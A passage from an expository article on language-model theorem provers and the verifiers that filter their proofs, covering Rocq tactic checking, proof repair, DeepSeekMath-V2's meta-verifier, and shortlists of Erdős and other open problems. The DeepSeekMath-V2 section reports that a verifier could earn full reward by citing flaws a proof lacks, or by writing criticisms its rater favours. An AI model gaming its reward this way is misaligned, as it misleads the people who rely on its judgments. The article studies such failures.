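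One of the paper's examples is a theorem about when a combined list of data items, stored one after another in memory, is correctly aligned from a given starting position. The natural method is induction, which proves the claim for a list by assuming it for the list without its first item. The shorter list starts at a later position, so the assumption has to cover every position. The model fixed the starting position before it began the induction. Rocq accepted both tactics, but the assumption now covered only the original position and could not be used for the shorter list.

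Sun and colleagues call their remedy validation with reflection. After a tactic that can split a goal or make it unprovable, the language model looks for counterexamples to the new goals. For inductions, it also checks whether the assumption is general enough. If it finds a problem, the program returns the proof to the last safe point and records the goal, the failed tactics and why they failed. The model reads this record before its next attempt. In the memory example, it then started the induction correctly and finished the proof.

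The researchers ran the prover on 200 theorems from real Rocq projects, with and without reflection. They tested both settings with two methods of finding useful lemmas, one that matches words in the goal and one that first writes a proof plan.

| Lemma search | Proved, no reflection | Proved, with reflection | Tokens per theorem, no reflection | Tokens per theorem, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
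| By matching words | 118 | 130 | 30,000 | 45,500 |
| By proof plan | 128 | 138 | 58,500 | 66,700 |

The gains over the unfiltered prover are 10.17% and 7.81% in relative terms, or 6 and 5 percentage points on the 200 theorems. This filter raises coverage, whereas the 2022 filter more than halved it.

The difference comes from what happens to unfiltered steps. In the 2022 search, a bad statement joined a large pool, and the search could still combine the good ones. RECENT-PROVER follows a single line of proof. Once it keeps a bad tactic, it has to work on the goals that tactic produced, and without reflection it cannot go back. A wrong rejection uses up only one of at most 25 rounds, and the model can try again. Filtering therefore prevents a severe loss in exchange for a small one. Wrongly accepting a tactic cannot make a finished proof unsound, because Rocq checks every tactic.

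Part of the gain could come from the extra computation. Reflection increased token use by 52% in the first comparison and 14% in the second, and the number of tokens used per proved theorem rose in both. Sun and colleagues did not give the unfiltered prover extra attempts to match this token use.

### Repairing a rejected step

A system that only resamples a rejected step gives the model no information about what was wrong with it. Repair gives the model the rejected attempt and the verifier's objection, so the next attempt is more likely to be valid if the objection is sound. As a verifier, GPT-5.5 sometimes rejected valid proofs for leaving out details that are conventionally omitted. Repair can also save these proofs, because the model can add the missing details.

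As with resampling, each new draft gives the verifier another chance to accept a flawed proof. Revision may be riskier if the model learns to phrase the flaw more persuasively.

VeriCoT provides some evidence of both effects. When a chain failed, the researchers gave the model the solver's findings and asked for a new version. Pass rates rose from 45% to 60% on ProofWriter, from 25% to 33% on BioASQ and from 15% to 25% on SARA. On ProofWriter, 78% of the chains that passed only after repair had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at once and 61% of all failed chains before repair. On BioASQ and SARA, the repaired chains were right 93% and 84% of the time, about as often as those that passed at once. Overall accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset, so repair mostly made the reasoning easier to verify and seldom changed a wrong answer into a right one.

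How much the system changes after a rejection also matters. QED, an open-source system that An, Ye and colleagues (2026) present in *QED*, writes complete informal proofs of research problems. In its harder mode, one agent first divides the proof into precise intermediate claims. When the verifier rejects a proof, another agent chooses among three responses:

- If the plan is sound and only the execution is wrong, the prover rewrites the proof under the same plan.
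- If the plan has a gap, the planner revises it before the prover tries again.
- If the whole approach is wrong, the planner starts afresh.

An and colleagues added these levels because models tended to abandon a workable strategy at the first difficult step. They tested two probability problems in a simpler mode, which returns the rejected proof and the verifier's report to the prover but does not fix a plan. The prover kept changing its strategy, produced manuscripts of at most ten pages and solved neither problem. With a fixed plan, the system proved both, in 20 and 15 pages. Ten direct attempts with GPT-5.5 Pro, five per problem, failed. The full system was already known to solve both problems, so the comparison favours it, but the results suggest that feedback alone was not enough.

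### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Repair depends on accurate criticism. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the usual way of training a verifier that reads informal proofs. They had experts score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded the verifier for scoring close to the experts. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score but citing flaws the proof didn't have.

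A second model, the meta-verifier, judges whether the problems that the verifier lists really exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate. The accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change, so it was no better as a filter that only accepts or rejects proofs. If its criticisms did improve, the proof writer receives fewer invented objections.

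For the hardest problems, the system combines strict filtering with repair:

1. It writes 64 proofs and has the verifier analyse each one 64 times.
2. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report a problem.
3. For each pair, it writes a revised proof that responds to the criticism, which gives up to 512 new proofs per round.
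4. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

Unanimity is a strict test. If each reading of a valid proof had an independent 2% chance of raising a false objection, only 27% of valid proofs would pass all 64 readings. This strictness is workable because the system has many candidate proofs and can revise a proof to remove whatever prompted an objection.

Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This suggests that the system accepted few invalid proofs on these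 24 problems. The paper does not report how many valid proofs failed at least one check, or how many problems the system would have solved under a less strict rule.

The researchers also used repeated checking to label new training proofs. A proof counted as correct if no analysis found a confirmed problem. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. The researchers sent disputed proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic process replaced the experts, so the verifier probably learned little from the borderline proofs on which it most needed correction.

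### A shortlist of Erdős problems

Unlike competition problems, open problems are not known to have solutions, and far fewer of the proposed proofs are likely to be valid. The odds formula implies that the same verifier will then produce a less reliable shortlist.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, to attempt 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia as a loop in which a generator writes a proof, a verifier examines it and a reviser responds. The verifier checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, and experts graded the proofs it accepted.

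| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the verifier | 212 |
| Answers that experts could grade clearly | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct for the problem as intended | 13 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% solved the intended problem. The verifier still saved the experts work by reducing the number of answers they had to read from 700 to 212.

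The count dropped from 63 to 13 because in 50 cases the system correctly proved a misreading of the problem. This is the same kind of translation error seen with Lean, although no formal language was involved. Lean would have accepted a formal proof of the misread statement, so formal checking alone would not have removed these answers. QED's verifier compares the original problem word by word with the claim that the proof establishes, because An and colleagues had seen models change a quantifier or prove a special case and present it as the full theorem.

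Feng and colleagues classified five of the 13 as apparently new solutions by the system and eight as solutions already in the literature. A later overview, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), reports that the system solved four open problems on its own.

The verifier passed flawed answers to 137 problems and accepted no answer to another 488, so at most 625 problems lacked a technically correct answer. The false-acceptance rate on such problems was therefore at least 22%. This rate is per problem, after any revisions, and the verifier's rate for a single draft could be much lower.

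The study can't establish how many valid proofs the verifier rejected, because experts graded only the shortlist and not the other 488 problems. Given the 63 correct answers on the shortlist, the verifier rejected about seven valid proofs if it accepts 90% of them, and 63 if it accepts half.

### The proofs that nobody graded

Later reports have the same gap. QED's verifier, running on GPT-5.5, examined 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects and accepted 17. Experts confirmed all 17. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it measures the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. With only 17 proofs, the true share could be as high as 16%, or higher if several of them address the same problem. To calculate the false acceptance rate f, we would need to know how many of the 197 rejected candidates were invalid. If ten of them were valid, the verifier accepted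 63% of the valid proofs. Those ten might not be lost, since a rejected draft can pass after revision.

The largest of these experiments used Bolzano, an open-source system (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026). In each round, several provers work in parallel, and a verifier decides which of their ideas enter the shared notes that they all read in the next round. The verifier is a language model, so it may admit a false lemma, which later agents may then repeat with growing confidence. This is the cow-and-grass problem from the 2022 search on a larger scale.

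Bolzano attempted about 3,800 open problems that other agents had extracted from research papers. It flagged 485 outputs as promising, and Zámečník and colleagues put the number of solved problems at 214, or 44% of those flagged. Most of that total is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments. For the 420 problems from one conference, they counted only four results that they had carefully checked and the original authors had confirmed, and for two of these the original authors had reviewed only the main idea. Bolzano flagged 41 outputs in that group, and the four confirmed results give a minimum for how many were correct but don't measure the filter's precision.

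Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,300 or so outputs. Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that their screening can miss useful results, so an unflagged problem may still have been solved. They also did not compare their results with those from using the underlying models directly.

Such comparisons are rare because they take so much expert time. An and colleagues explain that running QED with each component switched off would have multiplied the number of proofs for volunteer mathematicians to read. Reading a random sample of the rejected proofs would take less time. If experts read answers to 60 of the 488 Erdős problems that did not make the shortlist and found no valid proof, they could be 95% confident that the verifier had missed valid proofs for no more than about 24 of the 488.
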